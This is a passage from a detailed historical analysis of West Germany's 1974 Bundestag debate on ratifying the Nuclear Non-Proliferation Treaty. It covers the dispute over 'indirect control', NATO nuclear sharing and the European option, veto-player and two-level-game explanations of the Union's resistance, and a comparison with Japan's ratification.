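Carstens agreed with much of this. He called 1974 the worst moment imaginable for a final decision, because the alliance and European unification, which were supposed to balance the treaty, were both in poor shape. He also pointed out that Italy's parliament was dealing only with the verification agreement for the time being. But the government had forced the choice, and he thought rejecting the treaty would now do more harm than ratifying it.

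Bangemann said the harm was that other countries would suspect West Germany of wanting a share in nuclear weapons, and that the longer it protested, the more they would doubt it. Mertes called out that appearances must not dictate the decision. Carstens also objected to Bangemann's argument. He said that other people decide whether they have doubts about Germany, so a country that signs treaties to remove such doubts will never be finished. This is sensible as a general rule, but West German foreign policy had to deal with such suspicion, and Brandt had been warning since 1968 about the harm it did.

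Speaking for the government, Karl Moersch, the parliamentary state secretary in the Foreign Office, said that the Grand Coalition and its Western allies had already set the main direction of détente, and that Mertes was therefore attacking a common Western policy. A few days earlier, the American embassy's second-ranking diplomat had told Bonn that Washington was as interested as ever in German ratification.

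Mertes was right about the disappointments, but he did not say what event would show that the time to ratify had come. His former colleagues in the Foreign Office had also advised in 1968 against naming a date, and a postponement on these terms could have lasted indefinitely. West Germany waited more than a year anyway, and the meaning of "control" had become no clearer when it deposited its ratification on 2 May 1975, the same day as Italy.

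### Unequal duties and absent threshold states

Mertes judged the treaty by a 1965 UN General Assembly resolution that called for an acceptable balance between the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear states. He thought the nuclear states should have stopped building more weapons in return for the other states' renunciation of them, instead of only promising talks under Article VI. He could accept a world of two classes of states only if those talks soon produced lasting results. He did not count the American-Soviet arms agreements of 1972 as disarmament, and he objected to postponing actual disarmament until "Sankt-Nimmerleins-Tag", a German expression for a day that never comes.

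He also cited earlier statements by the coalition's own leaders against it. In October 1967 Scheel, then in opposition, had demanded that the treaty forbid nuclear states to threaten or blackmail others. The treaty contained no such ban, but Brandt's government now wanted parliament to approve it. In September 1973 Brandt had told the United Nations that the great dangers to humanity came from the great powers and not from the small ones.

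Mertes's best evidence was the list of countries that had joined. More than 80 states had ratified, but he thought it politically unfair to cite that number, because countries such as Afghanistan, Bolivia and the Vatican could not build a bomb and so gave up nothing. He counted twelve threshold states, the only ones making a real sacrifice, and just three of them had ratified. India, Israel and several Arab countries had stayed out, so the treaty did not apply in the regions that had most worried the Americans. In practice, he said, it bound only friends and allies of the United States.

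Richard Jaeger, a CSU deputy, asked Pawelczyk how many threshold states had ratified the treaty. Pawelczyk replied that more than 80 states had ratified it, but did not say how many of them were threshold states.

Carstens called the NPT the classic example of an unequal treaty and told the coalition's speakers that they would have impressed him more if they had admitted its faults. He also complained that West Germany was binding itself to the Soviet Union without receiving any useful promise in return. The FDP's parliamentary leader, Wolfgang Mischnick, brought up the old slogan about a "cosmic" Versailles, which he said Strauss had used after leaving the government and had never taken back.

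Moersch conceded that the treaty was an imperfect compromise. He argued that its overriding purpose was to limit the number of governments that could decide to use nuclear weapons, and that it had already done so even though some states in crisis regions had not joined. Pawelczyk added that each new nuclear power would make the weapons harder to control and further agreements harder to reach. Carstens had asked for proof that West German membership would make nuclear war less likely, and neither Moersch nor Pawelczyk could offer any. This was a demanding standard, since the treaty was supposed to work through the restraint of many countries at once.

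The government had a better answer on industry, and Birrenbach supported it. The United States was negotiating with the IAEA to open its most sensitive civilian plants, such as uranium enrichment plants, to full inspection, and the rest to spot checks. France had promised its European partners not to seek commercial advantage from staying outside the treaty. The verification agreement limited inspections largely to instruments at certain points in the flow of nuclear material, and governments could reject individual inspectors. Birrenbach reported that the committee considered the conditions for fair competition largely met. Mertes still quoted an October 1973 warning from the Deutsches Atomforum, the nuclear industry's association, that uneven inspections could threaten the industry's survival. He did not doubt, however, that the Americans would keep their word.

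Later events bore out much of what Mertes said about the threshold states.

| Threshold states on Mertes's list | Position in February 1974 | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, Sweden | Had ratified | Stayed non-nuclear |
| Italy, Japan, Switzerland, West Germany | Had signed | Ratified between 1975 and 1977 and stayed non-nuclear |
| Argentina, Brazil | Had not signed | Ran nuclear programmes outside the treaty, then joined in 1995 and 1998 |
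| South Africa | Had not signed | Built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991 |
| India | Had not signed | Exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, tested weapons in 1998 and never joined |
| Israel | Had not signed | Never joined and almost certainly has nuclear weapons |

India's explosion came three months after Moersch had told the Bundestag that the treaty had already reached its goal. All the threshold states that acquired nuclear weapons had refused to sign. But a West German refusal would hardly have persuaded India or Israel to join, and the other threshold states that had signed all ratified within about three years. West Germany was therefore not alone in its sacrifice, as Mertes had feared it would be.

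His doubts about disarmament were also justified for a long time, because the superpowers' stockpiles kept growing until the mid-1980s. He was right, too, when he said that the treaty's 25-year term really meant forever, since its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

Mertes also complained that the NPT gave up a link the West had maintained for almost twenty years, under which it made concessions on security only if Moscow moved on the German question. Yet Bonn's renunciation of nuclear weapons kept some bargaining value after ratification. In the 1990 treaty that settled the external terms of reunification, both German governments reaffirmed it to the four wartime powers, including the Soviet Union, and Moscow agreed to a united Germany. Moscow had much bigger reasons for agreeing, so this does not prove that Bonn should have held out in 1974, but it suggests that Bonn gave up less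 by ratifying than Mertes thought.

### What "indirect control" could cover

Mertes said that the ambiguity of Articles I and II decided the opponents' vote. The argument ran as follows:

1. The two articles forbid a non-nuclear state to receive control over nuclear weapons, directly or indirectly, as well as the weapons themselves.
2. Neither the treaty nor the American interpretations define control, although the government itself called it the substance of the treaty.
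3. The gap was no accident. In the Geneva negotiations of 1965 and 1966, Moscow had rejected every definition that would have satisfied Bonn.
4. Moscow had more reason to exploit the gap against West Germany than against anyone else. The country lay on the front line, disputed the division of Germany and was helping to build a stronger Western Europe.
5. By ratifying, West Germany would therefore take on a legal duty towards the Soviet Union whose extent nobody in the Bundestag knew.

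Carstens offered evidence for the fourth step. He had taken part in the early treaty talks as an official and remembered Rusk saying that Moscow's only aim in the negotiation was to get West Germany's signature.

The word "indirect" raised questions about the Nuclear Planning Group as well as about the American warheads for West German missiles and aircraft. West German ministers sat in this NATO committee, which discusses when and how the alliance might use nuclear weapons. They could not fire the weapons, but they could influence the plans. Whether such influence is a form of control depends on how much influence one means.

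The six American interpretations answered questions from the allies. Their basic rule was that whatever the treaty does not forbid remains permitted. The treaty covers nuclear bombs and warheads, but not the aircraft and missiles that carry them. The parts that Scheel had read out in 1969 allow joint planning only if it transfers no control. They also allow American warheads on allied territory, because no transfer takes place "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", and at that point the treaty would no longer apply.

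These answers cover the arrangements NATO had at the time, but they do not define control and could not have, because their own limits depend on the term. They allow joint planning unless it transfers control, so anyone asking how much planning is too much must already know what control means.

The gap is clearest when the American answers are compared with the broadest reading of the treaty that a hostile government might try. The last column of the table gives this hypothetical reading, which Moscow is not known to have taken on every point.

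| Arrangement | American interpretations | Widest reading of "indirect control" |
|---|---|---|
| West German ministers help to plan NATO's nuclear strategy | Allowed if no control passes to them | Forbidden as a share in decisions |
| West German aircraft stand ready to carry American bombs | Allowed, since aircraft are not weapons under the treaty | Forbidden as access to the bombs |
| NATO owns a fleet with its own warheads | Forbidden | Forbidden |
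| West Germany helps to pay for French weapons and gets a vote on their use | Not addressed | Forbidden |
| A European federation inherits French weapons | Allowed | Forbidden as a transfer to a group of states |

Washington probably had little choice but to leave the definition unclear. Moscow would have had to endorse NATO's arrangements in writing if the definition had clearly permitted them, and a clear ban would have divided the alliance. In 1968 Schnippenkötter called the result "a quite conscious dissent" between the superpowers. The Wilson Center notes that opponents still raised the issue in 1974, though it was less central to their case than before Bonn signed.

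Bangemann replied that human language can never rule out every difference of interpretation. In his view, Bonn had reduced the danger as far as was reasonable, and no disagreement remained in practice. He was right that perfect clarity was impossible, but Mertes was objecting to the most important word in the treaty and to a disagreement that both of its drafters had known about when they wrote it. Mertes cited an American study of Soviet treaty practice by Jan Triska and Robert Slusser, which advised governments to insist on exact wording with Moscow and to avoid agreements that the two sides could read differently.

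Moersch argued instead that real control over nuclear weapons cannot be shared. He quoted a speech in which Scheel had said that no sovereign government would give up even part of the final decision to use its nuclear weapons. Bonn had learned this from the failure of the Multilateral Force. On that view, NATO's consultations did not come near what the treaty prohibited, because the American president kept the final decision. This reading is sensible and fits how NATO works, but it was only one party's reading, and Mertes was worried about how another party would read the treaty.

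### What Soviet silence was worth

The majority's main legal argument concerned an official session in Geneva on 28 April 1967, where the American delegation gave the Soviet delegation a paper containing the interpretations of the treaty. The Soviets accepted it without objecting. The Americans had already presented the interpretations to the NATO Council on 20 April. In July 1968 members of the American government explained them to a Senate committee, which put on the public record what the United States thought it was ratifying. The Soviet Union then ratified the treaty without contesting the interpretations.

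Pawelczyk explained that a state does not adopt another state's interpretation by formally receiving it and saying nothing, so the Soviet Union remained free to read the treaty differently. But having raised no objection, it could no longer accuse a country of breaking the treaty by acting on that interpretation. The International Court of Justice had reasoned similarly in 1962, when it awarded the temple of Preah Vihear to Cambodia partly because Thailand had long failed to object to a map.

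Mertes called out that the opponents had never denied this. He disputed how much protection it gave. A legal defence helps before a court or among friendly governments, but he expected political pressure, for which a plausible reading of the treaty would be enough. Birrenbach had already written that if Moscow returned to its old views after all this, it would be using them as a mere pretext, and that this would be a political problem, not a problem of the treaty. He thought a Soviet government that wanted to put pressure on Bonn would do so with or without the NPT, while Mertes thought the treaty would make the pressure more effective.

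The Soviet silence was probably stronger evidence of consent than Mertes allowed, though weaker than the coalition claimed. Pawelczyk hinted that the two governments had prepared the handover together, and that this was probably why the Soviets did not object. If so, their silence came close to consent. But the treaty was still a draft in April 1967, and a government can easily stay silent about a draft. The second Soviet silence is stronger evidence, because Moscow ratified the final text after the Americans had publicly explained their reading of it.

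### The Soviet memorandum of 21 November 1967

Seven months after the Geneva meeting, Moscow sent Kiesinger's government a memorandum about a mutual renunciation of force. It included a declaration for Bonn to make, in which West Germany would promise to suppress militarism and Nazism and to give up acquiring and producing nuclear weapons, as well as "access" to them in direct or indirect form. Moscow added in a note that it would drop the nuclear passage if West Germany joined the NPT.

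Mertes reasoned that if NPT membership could replace the promise, Moscow must have thought that both ruled out the same things. By this reasoning, the Soviets read the NPT as forbidding access to nuclear weapons as well as control over them. Access is a much broader term than control. A West German crew that trains to drop an American bomb has no control over it in peacetime, but arguably has a kind of access.

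The memorandum shows that Moscow had not given up the wider language after April 1967. It does not quite prove Mertes's conclusion, because a negotiator may open with an ambitious demand and settle for less, and the Soviet Union badly wanted the German signature. No later speaker in the debate answered this evidence directly. Birrenbach's text comes closest by dismissing such statements as views Moscow had held before ratification and not repeated since.

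Another of Mertes's documents supports the majority's case better than his own. In April 1968 the Soviet government spokesman Leonid Zamyatin said that the Nuclear Planning Group apparently did not deal with the spread of nuclear weapons, so its meetings were no "direct violation" of the planned treaty. He also complained that they did nothing for peace. Mertes presumably noticed the word "direct", which left room for an indirect violation. Still, the Soviet government had publicly declined to call the group illegal, and Pawelczyk could add that West Germany had taken part in it for years without a Soviet protest about the treaty.

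Several speakers thought the opponents were creating the danger they feared. Hans-Jürgen Wischnewski of the SPD quoted a warning by a *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* journalist that the opposition would strengthen the Soviet reading by taking it too seriously. Bangemann said that even the minority had agreed in committee to avoid needless talk about problems of interpretation. This argument had some merit, because Moscow could later quote a Bundestag speech that called Bonn's legal position uncertain. But deputies could hardly examine the treaty properly without discussing its weakest point.

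In committee, the government had cited *rebus sic stantibus*, the doctrine about changed circumstances, as a further safeguard. Adenauer claimed to have discussed the doctrine with Dulles in 1954, and it offered a possible way out if the treaty ever harmed German interests. Mertes was uneasy about invoking it because, he said, the Federal Republic had to keep its word after the Nazis' broken treaties. He still thought the reference useful, given the pressure on Bonn to join.

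### NATO's nuclear weapons after ratification

The Soviet Union never used the NPT to break up NATO's nuclear arrangements. It came closest in 1987, when the superpowers were negotiating the removal of their medium-range missiles. West Germany owned 72 Pershing 1a missiles with American warheads and at first wanted to keep them. Moscow insisted that the warheads be removed, and Soviet officials suggested that West German possession of such missiles was hard to reconcile with the NPT. In August, Chancellor Helmut Kohl of the CDU promised to scrap the missiles once the superpowers had removed their own.

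Mertes had predicted something like this, saying that Moscow valued treaties partly because it could cite them in public to support other kinds of pressure. But the treaty was at most a secondary factor in 1987. Kohl gave way because the missiles were blocking an agreement that Washington also wanted.

Germans who wanted their country less involved with nuclear weapons later raised the objection based on Article II, whereas Mertes had wanted to protect Germany's part in NATO's defence. A motion by the left-wing party Die Linke, covered in the Bundestag's *Abzug der Atomwaffen aus Deutschland* (2007), cited the article in calling for the removal of nuclear weapons from Germany. A Green motion, summarised in the Bundestag's *Neue Dynamik für nukleare Abrüstung* (2015), called on the government to withdraw from NATO nuclear sharing, so the practice had continued for forty years under the treaty.

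Russia revived the dispute in the 2010s, when it began to argue openly that nuclear sharing violates Articles I and II, the reading Mertes had feared. In 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus and justified this by saying that the United States had long done the same with its allies. The ambiguity lasted as long as Mertes expected, but no German government has ended nuclear sharing because of it.

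### A federal Europe and a looser partnership

The European option also raised the question of control. If West Germany joined a united Europe that included France, it would belong to a state with French nuclear weapons, and the committee had to decide whether that would break Article II.

The majority said no, relying on the law of state succession, which governs what happens to a state's rights, duties and property when another state replaces it. If France, West Germany and their neighbours formed a federation with one government in charge of defence and related foreign policy, France would no longer exist as a separate military power, and its warheads would belong to the new state, along with its barracks and warships. Bangemann pointed out that a transfer requires a giver and a receiver. In this case nobody would hand weapons to West Germany, which would also have ceased to be a separate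 power.

He also argued from the treaty's purpose, which is to prevent an increase in the number of nuclear powers. A federation that included France but not Britain would leave the number unchanged, and one that included both would reduce it by one. The sixth American interpretation allowed succession for such a federation, even if it left matters such as schools or policing to its members. Both wings of the Union agreed that the treaty gave Moscow no legal right to interfere in European unification.

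When Pawelczyk explained the succession argument, Mertes interrupted to say that the problem was the steps toward a European union, not its final stage. Governments rarely merge their armies all at once, and a looser partnership seemed a more likely beginning. France might keep its weapons and its own government, for example, while West Germany paid part of the cost and received a seat on a joint council that chose targets or approved the use of the weapons. Both states would still exist, so succession could not apply. West Germany could compare the council to the planning it already did in NATO if the council only gave advice, but a West German vote that could decide whether France fired would look very much like indirect control.

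Pawelczyk replied that Britain and France would never share their foreign and defence policy before all the terms of a union were settled, so defence would be merged last. Birrenbach reported that the committee had also answered that the treaty allowed a partnership between Britain and France alone, since both already had the bomb. If any other arrangement conflicted with the treaty, it would fail anyway because the possible partners were themselves parties to the treaty. Bangemann used the same reasoning as a fallback, arguing that some members of the European Community had already ratified, so German ratification would not create any new obstacle to European unity.

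This fallback works for a union of the whole Community, but not for the case that mattered most, nuclear sharing between France and West Germany. France had not joined the NPT and was free to share its weapons with any country. As long as West Germany also stayed out, the treaty placed no obstacle to such an arrangement, but German ratification would create one. The opponents therefore had the better legal argument on this point, although the practical loss was small, since de Gaulle had ended the nuclear cooperation of the 1950s and no French government was offering to revive it.

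Both sides also cited a 1969 statement by Gromyko, who had rejected any transfer of nuclear weapons to other states or alliances. Pawelczyk found it remarkable that Gromyko's list left out a federated European state. Mertes reminded him that Gromyko had also mentioned groupings of states "of whatever kind". The two observations are compatible, because a federation is arguably one state rather than a grouping, while a Franco-German council would clearly be covered by Gromyko's wording.

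The government promised to make a declaration about the European option when it deposited the ratification. Carstens said this promise had been an important reason for the CDU/CSU's yes votes, and he wanted the declaration to protect every stage towards a European union. Manfred Wörner (CDU) had asked in the defence committee for a text that expressly mentioned nuclear weapons. The coalition refused because Britain and France had made clear that they opposed sharing nuclear weapons, Ireland was neutral, and an explicit claim would only provoke objections from Bonn's partners. Pawelczyk suspected that the CDU/CSU mainly wanted a text that could unite its two wings.

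Moscow never tried to use the NPT to stop the Community from growing into the European Union, so the clash over European unity never came. But the Union did not become the kind of state that the sixth interpretation requires, so nobody has tested the succession argument in Europe. The nearest precedent is the breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991, after which Russia took over its status as a nuclear power, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined the NPT as non-nuclear states.

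France joined the treaty in 1992, so Article I now forbids it from giving a partner the kind of vote Mertes had in mind. When President Emmanuel Macron offered in March 2025 to discuss how French nuclear weapons might protect other European countries, he said the decision to use them would remain with the French president.

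## Who could block the treaty, and what the resistance changed

At the end of the debate on 20 February 1974, the Bundestag approved the treaty, although 90 Union deputies voted against it. Just over five years earlier, a threat Strauss made among friends had probably been enough to keep West Germany from signing it. The opponents' power to block the treaty had changed much more than their arguments. Two theories from political science help explain why.

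### Veto players and two-level games

George Tsebelis, in *Veto Players* (2002), defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. A politician who objects loudly is not a veto player if the change can go ahead without their agreement. Some veto players are institutional, such as a second chamber that must consent to a law. Others are partisan, which in a country like West Germany mainly means the parties in a governing coalition.

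Suppose that a decision needs the agreement of *n* veto players. Let W₁ be the set of all policies that the first of them prefers to the status quo, W₂ the same set for the second, and so on. They can then agree only on a policy that lies in every set:

W = W₁ ∩ W₂ ∩ … ∩ Wₙ

If W is empty, the status quo continues, even if every veto player dislikes it. Adding a veto player can shrink W but never enlarge it. Tsebelis therefore expects change to be harder when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart. A chamber or party that decides by simple majority is usually easier to win over if its members disagree.

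Robert Putnam, in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), describes negotiators as playing a game at two levels. They bargain with other governments over a draft, and they need approval for it at home, from a parliament or from parties and ministries whose support they need. Putnam's "win-set" is the set of all drafts that would gain this approval in a yes-or-no vote. Governments can agree only on a draft in both sides' win-sets, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely.

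A small win-set can also strengthen a negotiator, an idea Putnam took from the economist Thomas Schelling. If a negotiator can credibly say that parliament would reject the current text, the other side has a reason to improve it. The tactic works only if the other side believes the claim and wants the agreement enough to make concessions for it, and if the legislature would accept some version of the agreement.

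In his letter of February 1967, Strauss named no terms he would accept, so Washington had no reason to offer him concessions. The list of improvements that Schnippenkötter and his colleagues drew up was more useful for bargaining, because other governments could at least try to meet those demands.

West Germany had no seat at the talks in Geneva and had to work through Washington, but its signature gave it leverage. According to *West Germany's Signature of the NPT* (2018), the Soviet Union made that signature a condition of its own ratification, and the United States wanted to ratify at the same time as the Soviet Union.

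### Who had to agree at each stage

| | 1967–69 | 1969–72 | 1973–74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Signature | Signature, then the inspection agreement | Ratification |
| Who had to agree | CDU and SPD, and in practice the CSU | SPD and FDP for the signature; Euratom and the IAEA for the inspection agreement | SPD and FDP in the Bundestag; possibly the Bundesrat |
| Who merely objected | Sceptical diplomats and conservative newspapers | CDU and CSU | CSU and part of the CDU |
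| Available threats | The CSU could split the Union; the SPD could leave the coalition | The Union could try to topple Brandt or defeat a later bill | Union-led states could reject the verification agreement |
| Outcome | Neither signature nor refusal | Signature in November 1969, with ratification on hold | Approval in both chambers |

The Grand Coalition did not need the CSU's votes, and a majority of its ministers could lawfully have approved the signature. But Tsebelis counts every party in a coalition as a veto player, because a partner that the others overrule may leave. The CSU's veto depended on Kiesinger, who had more to lose than the SPD if the CSU left. The SPD could in turn have left over a formal refusal to sign. No alternative to the status quo was therefore acceptable to every coalition party, so the government neither signed the treaty nor formally refused to.

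The CSU and the larger CDU lost their veto over the treaty in 1969 because Brandt's new government did not depend on them. The CSU still had the same 49 seats as in 1965, the same chairman and the same opinion of the treaty. The Union came close to regaining a veto in the spring of 1972, when the government had lost its majority, but no NPT bill was before the Bundestag at the time.

Brandt's signature also changed what would happen if Bonn did nothing. Before November 1969, West Germany could stay outside the treaty by doing nothing, with few immediate consequences. By 1973, doing nothing would have held up an inspection agreement that the country shared with its Euratom partners. Kuentzel argues that staying out would by then have broken up the common nuclear market, and that without the agreement the United States would have had to stop its fuel deliveries. A CDU deputy who disliked the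 treaty as much as ever could reasonably prefer ratification to those outcomes. Kiesinger supported ratification in 1974, which suggests that his earlier delay had more to do with his position than his convictions.

The Bundesrat was the opposition's last chance to block the treaty. The NPT bill did not need its consent, but Kuentzel thinks the CDU/CSU could have used its majority there to reject the verification agreement and thereby block the treaty too. Richard Stücklen of the CSU openly called for this in the *Bayernkurier*. The idea was conceivable because the CDU/CSU's deputies had voted 63 to 57 against ratification on 12 December 1973, after a four-hour meeting and against Carstens's advice.

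But the Union was too divided to use whatever veto it may have had in the Bundesrat. The states it led had only 21 of the 41 votes and needed all of them to block the treaty. Four belonged to Rhineland-Palatinate, whose premier, Helmut Kohl, was also the CDU's national chairman and favoured ratification. In March 1974 only Bavaria proposed sending the treaty to the committee that mediates between the two chambers, and the Bundesrat approved the treaty.

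### How much delay the Union caused

West Germany signed nearly seventeen months after the treaty opened for signature. There is good evidence that resistance in the Union caused part of this delay. Brandt had asked Kiesinger for a signature in early autumn 1968, and once Brandt became chancellor, he obtained one in less than six weeks.

The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia also contributed to the delay. *Die Außenpolitik der Großen Koalition unter dem Druck der innenpolitischen Ereignisse*, a study of the coalition's foreign policy, credits Kiesinger with skilfully postponing approval against the wishes of both superpowers and his own foreign minister, but says that the "Prague tragedy" helped him most. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had signed shortly before the invasion. Italy, which had many of the same complaints as West Germany, signed five months after the invasion, and West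 Germany signed ten months after Italy. Those ten months are a rough estimate of the delay caused by the Union, but perhaps too high, since Switzerland and Japan waited as long as West Germany without an opponent like Strauss in the cabinet.

The delay may have affected other countries too. The United States and the Soviet Union ratified the treaty only after Brandt's government had made clear that it intended to sign, and they might have ratified sooner if West Germany had decided earlier. But the treaty also needed forty other ratifications to enter into force, and it was still well short of them when West Germany signed.

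The Union caused little of the five-year delay between West Germany's signature and ratification. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had no comparable opposition at home and had signed 15 months before West Germany, yet they deposited their ratifications on the same day as it did, 2 May 1975. All four countries had been waiting for the inspection agreement and then for one another.

### Changes to the treaty and its interpretations

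Kuentzel believes that no government without nuclear weapons influenced the treaty's wording more than Bonn's. His evidence for German influence is strong, but it does not show that the Union's resistance was responsible, because someone else wanted the same thing on each of the main points.

| Subject | What Bonn wanted | Result | Who else mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | A role for Euratom, and checks on nuclear material instead of whole plants | Largely achieved | The Euratom states and the European Commission |
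| Duration | A term of five to ten years, after which each state could leave on notice | A vote on extension after 25 years | Italy, which made the proposal jointly with Bonn |
| NATO's nuclear arrangements | Confirmation that they could continue | Achieved in the American interpretations | The United States, which also wanted to keep them |
| European option | A looser American condition | Refused | Italy, which supported Bonn |

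The Americans had made their largest concession on inspections. Their draft of January 1967 gave inspections to the IAEA alone and applied its safeguards to all peaceful nuclear activity. The final Article III lets states negotiate with the agency jointly, which allowed Euratom to keep its inspectors. It also ties inspections to nuclear material, so a reprocessing plant could be exported without consulting the agency as long as it did not yet contain a significant amount of such material. German industry and its allies in the ministries had sought this limit, and Brandt's party had also demanded protection for civilian nuclear energy since 1965.

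Bonn asked for a short term because its diplomats feared that a country with Germany's history could never use the right of withdrawal without taking the blame, whereas it could leave quietly if the treaty expired. Strauss thought it was a mistake to negotiate over such details at all.

The wording of Article II is harder to explain. The American draft of 1965 had banned helping others to make nuclear weapons, which was Strauss's main objection to it. That ban was missing from the draft of August 1967. Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) criticised the omission, but the superpowers did not restore the ban. Kuentzel does not know whether German wishes played a part. He thinks it more likely that Washington and Moscow were protecting their own freedom, for instance to use uranium from non-nuclear countries as they liked.

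The best argument for a larger Union role comes from Putnam's theory. American negotiators knew that both superpowers needed the German signature and that Kiesinger might not be able to deliver it. They may therefore have conceded more than they would have to a government that was certain to sign. Proving this would require an American record showing that negotiators made a particular concession because they feared the Union would block the treaty. The results suggest otherwise, since Bonn did best where its partners or Washington shared its aims. On the European option, which mattered most to Strauss, West Germany and Italy tried until the last minute, and failed, to delete the words that required a united Europe to control *all* its external security.

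### Changes to Germany's declarations

The declarations of 1969 included many of the Union's concerns, although Brandt did not need its votes to sign. Most of them came from a list the Grand Coalition had drawn up that August, so the Union shared the credit with the Foreign Office and the SPD. In one passage, Bonn reserved the freedom to take any measures allowed by the UN Charter's right of self-defence if its supreme interests were in danger. Kuentzel reads this as claiming a right to leave the treaty at once, without the three months' notice that Article X requires.

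The Union's influence is clearest in the declaration that Bonn made when it deposited its ratification in 1975. The Union had proposed a new statement on European unity at the bill's first reading, and Brandt spent several weeks working out the wording with Gerhard Schröder, the former defence minister, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee. The declaration stated that no provision of the treaty could be interpreted as hindering European unification, "especially the creation of a European Union with appropriate competences". Carstens had cited the promise of this declaration as a reason for the Union's yes votes.

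The text did not mention nuclear weapons. Uwe Nerlich, a strategist at a research institute near Munich that advised the government, had warned in a confidential study that loud claims to a European bomb would provoke Moscow and force Bonn's allies to distance themselves. Kuentzel thinks the vague wording followed this advice.

The government had a majority in the Bundestag and could have refused the Union any declaration, but according to Kuentzel, it wanted as much agreement between the parties as possible. The uncertain position in the Bundesrat gave it another reason to keep CDU moderates content. The government conceded little, because the declaration bound nobody else and the stricter American interpretation remained in place. Of the changes the Union may have brought about, the declaration can be traced to it most confidently, but it had the least legal force.

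### Why West Germany joined

Scholars disagree about why West Germany accepted the treaty, and their explanations give the Union very different degrees of importance.

Gene Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that promises of protection may not be enough to stop an ally from seeking nuclear weapons, and that the protector may also have to threaten to abandon it. Nicholas Miller (2016) explains the reasoning in *Article Review 50*. An ally in a dangerous place can never be sure that its protector will stay, so it has a motive to seek its own weapons even while protected. A threat to leave can overcome this motive if the ally depends heavily on the protector's forces and believes that they will stay if it complies. By Gerzhoy's count, 12 of 27 American allies explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection.

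If he is right, West Germany's dependence on American troops had largely settled the matter, and the Union could affect only the timing and the terms. One of his main pieces of evidence is a conversation in February 1968, in which Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, warned Barzel that if West Germany refused to sign and built its own bomb, the country would tear the alliance apart and might well be destroyed itself. This was a threat, but it concerned a bomb that Kiesinger's government was not planning to build. Barzel seems to have left the warning out of his written report to Kiesinger, who in any case did not sign.

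Miller finds the argument about coercion convincing but asks what kind of assurance an ally also needs. The United States kept its troops in West Germany, yet Bonn's interest in nuclear weapons revived when Washington gave up the Multilateral Force. He also asks why Bonn did not foresee the pressure, and suggests that the United States had no reputation for enforcing non-proliferation until the 1970s.

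Other accounts put more weight on the change of government and see the Union as the decisive obstacle until it lost office. The Wilson Center stresses that West Germany signed only after the 1969 election replaced the Grand Coalition. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, notes that Kiesinger never approved the treaty, although Johnson discussed it with him at length in April 1967.

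The change of government explains when West Germany signed much better than American pressure does. The country depended on the United States as heavily in August 1969 as in November, but by November it had a different cabinet. Even so, dependence on the alliance made a permanent refusal very unlikely. The change of government does not explain why Kiesinger had privately expected to have to sign eventually, or why many Union deputies voted for ratification while in opposition.

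Harald Müller, in *Germany and the Nonproliferation Treaty*, gives the Union a much smaller part, writing that conservatives "grumbled, but did not seriously put up a fight". This fairly describes the last stage. Kuentzel found no real CSU campaign during the ratification debate, and only two articles against the treaty in the *Bayernkurier* in those months. Müller's description does not fit 1967–69, when the CSU's chairman was prepared to break up the Union over the treaty.

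Kuentzel's own explanation also makes the Union less distinctive, but for a different reason. He argues that a small circle of experts and politicians from several parties wanted to keep West Germany's nuclear options open and shaped policy under successive governments. On this view, the Union was the loudest part of a much wider resistance. This explains well why the demands of 1967 resemble the declarations of 1969 and 1975. But it understates the disagreement over signing the treaty, which Brandt wanted to do in 1968 and Strauss was determined to prevent.

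### The Japanese comparison

Comparing West Germany with Japan helps test how much the West German change of government mattered, because Japan joined the treaty without a change of ruling party. Japan signed in February 1970 and ratified in June 1976, and the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) governed throughout.

Many of Japan's worries resembled West Germany's. Declassified records described in The Japan Times' *Japan opted out of nukes in '69* (2007) show that in September 1969 the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, urged Japan to join the treaty, while Tokyo feared for its civilian nuclear industry. Japan's foreign minister, Kiichi Aichi, replied that Japan could build nuclear weapons but that its people were firmly resolved not to.

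The LDP's opponents of the treaty left clearer evidence of their influence than the Union did. In 1973 the United States wanted Japan to promise in a joint statement that it would ratify the treaty. According to The Japan Times' *Japan refused to promise NPT passage in '73 statement with U.S* (2008), Tokyo refused, citing opposition among LDP lawmakers. In public it said that the nuclear powers should disarm first, but the documents indicate that it wanted to avoid upsetting party members who favoured a Japanese bomb. This was the tactic Putnam describes, and it worked, as the statement of 1 August contained no such promise.

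Japanese governments normally cleared bills with the LDP's committees before sending them to parliament, so a determined faction could hold up a treaty even though the LDP would count as a single veto player in a count of parties. The LDP's sceptics therefore kept the kind of power to delay a treaty from inside that the CSU lost in October 1969, and the government had to win them over.

It did so partly with American help. By April 1975 the foreign minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, had agreed on the wording of renewed security assurances with Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in Washington. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *NPT Issue (Briefing of Minister Miyazawa's Visit to the United States)* (1975) records that he reported to the heads of four LDP policy bodies on 14 April. One of them, Arita, wanted the prime minister, Takeo Miki, to obtain a joint statement on the security treaty as well, and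 made this a condition for settling the party's position. Arita also demanded a stronger Japanese inspection system, without which treatment equal to Euratom's would mean little.

Other LDP leaders had different conditions. In the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *The NPT Issue (Views of LDP leaders)* (1975), the chairman of the party's policy council promised to try to get a decision within a week. The secretary-general, Yasuhiro Nakasone, said that ratification depended on diplomatic efforts at the treaty's coming review conference, and wanted the nuclear powers to promise not to attack states without nuclear weapons. A month earlier, he had discussed the conference with the West German ambassador in Tokyo, Wilhelm Grewe, who had opposed the treaty when he was at NATO.

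The delay had other causes besides resistance in the LDP. Japan also wanted inspection terms as good as Euratom's. A Foreign Ministry table of August 1974, published by the Wilson Center, lists an agreement in principle with the IAEA among the arguments for ratifying, and also mentions better relations with China. The LDP stayed in power, but its leadership also changed in December 1974, when Miki replaced Kakuei Tanaka as prime minister.

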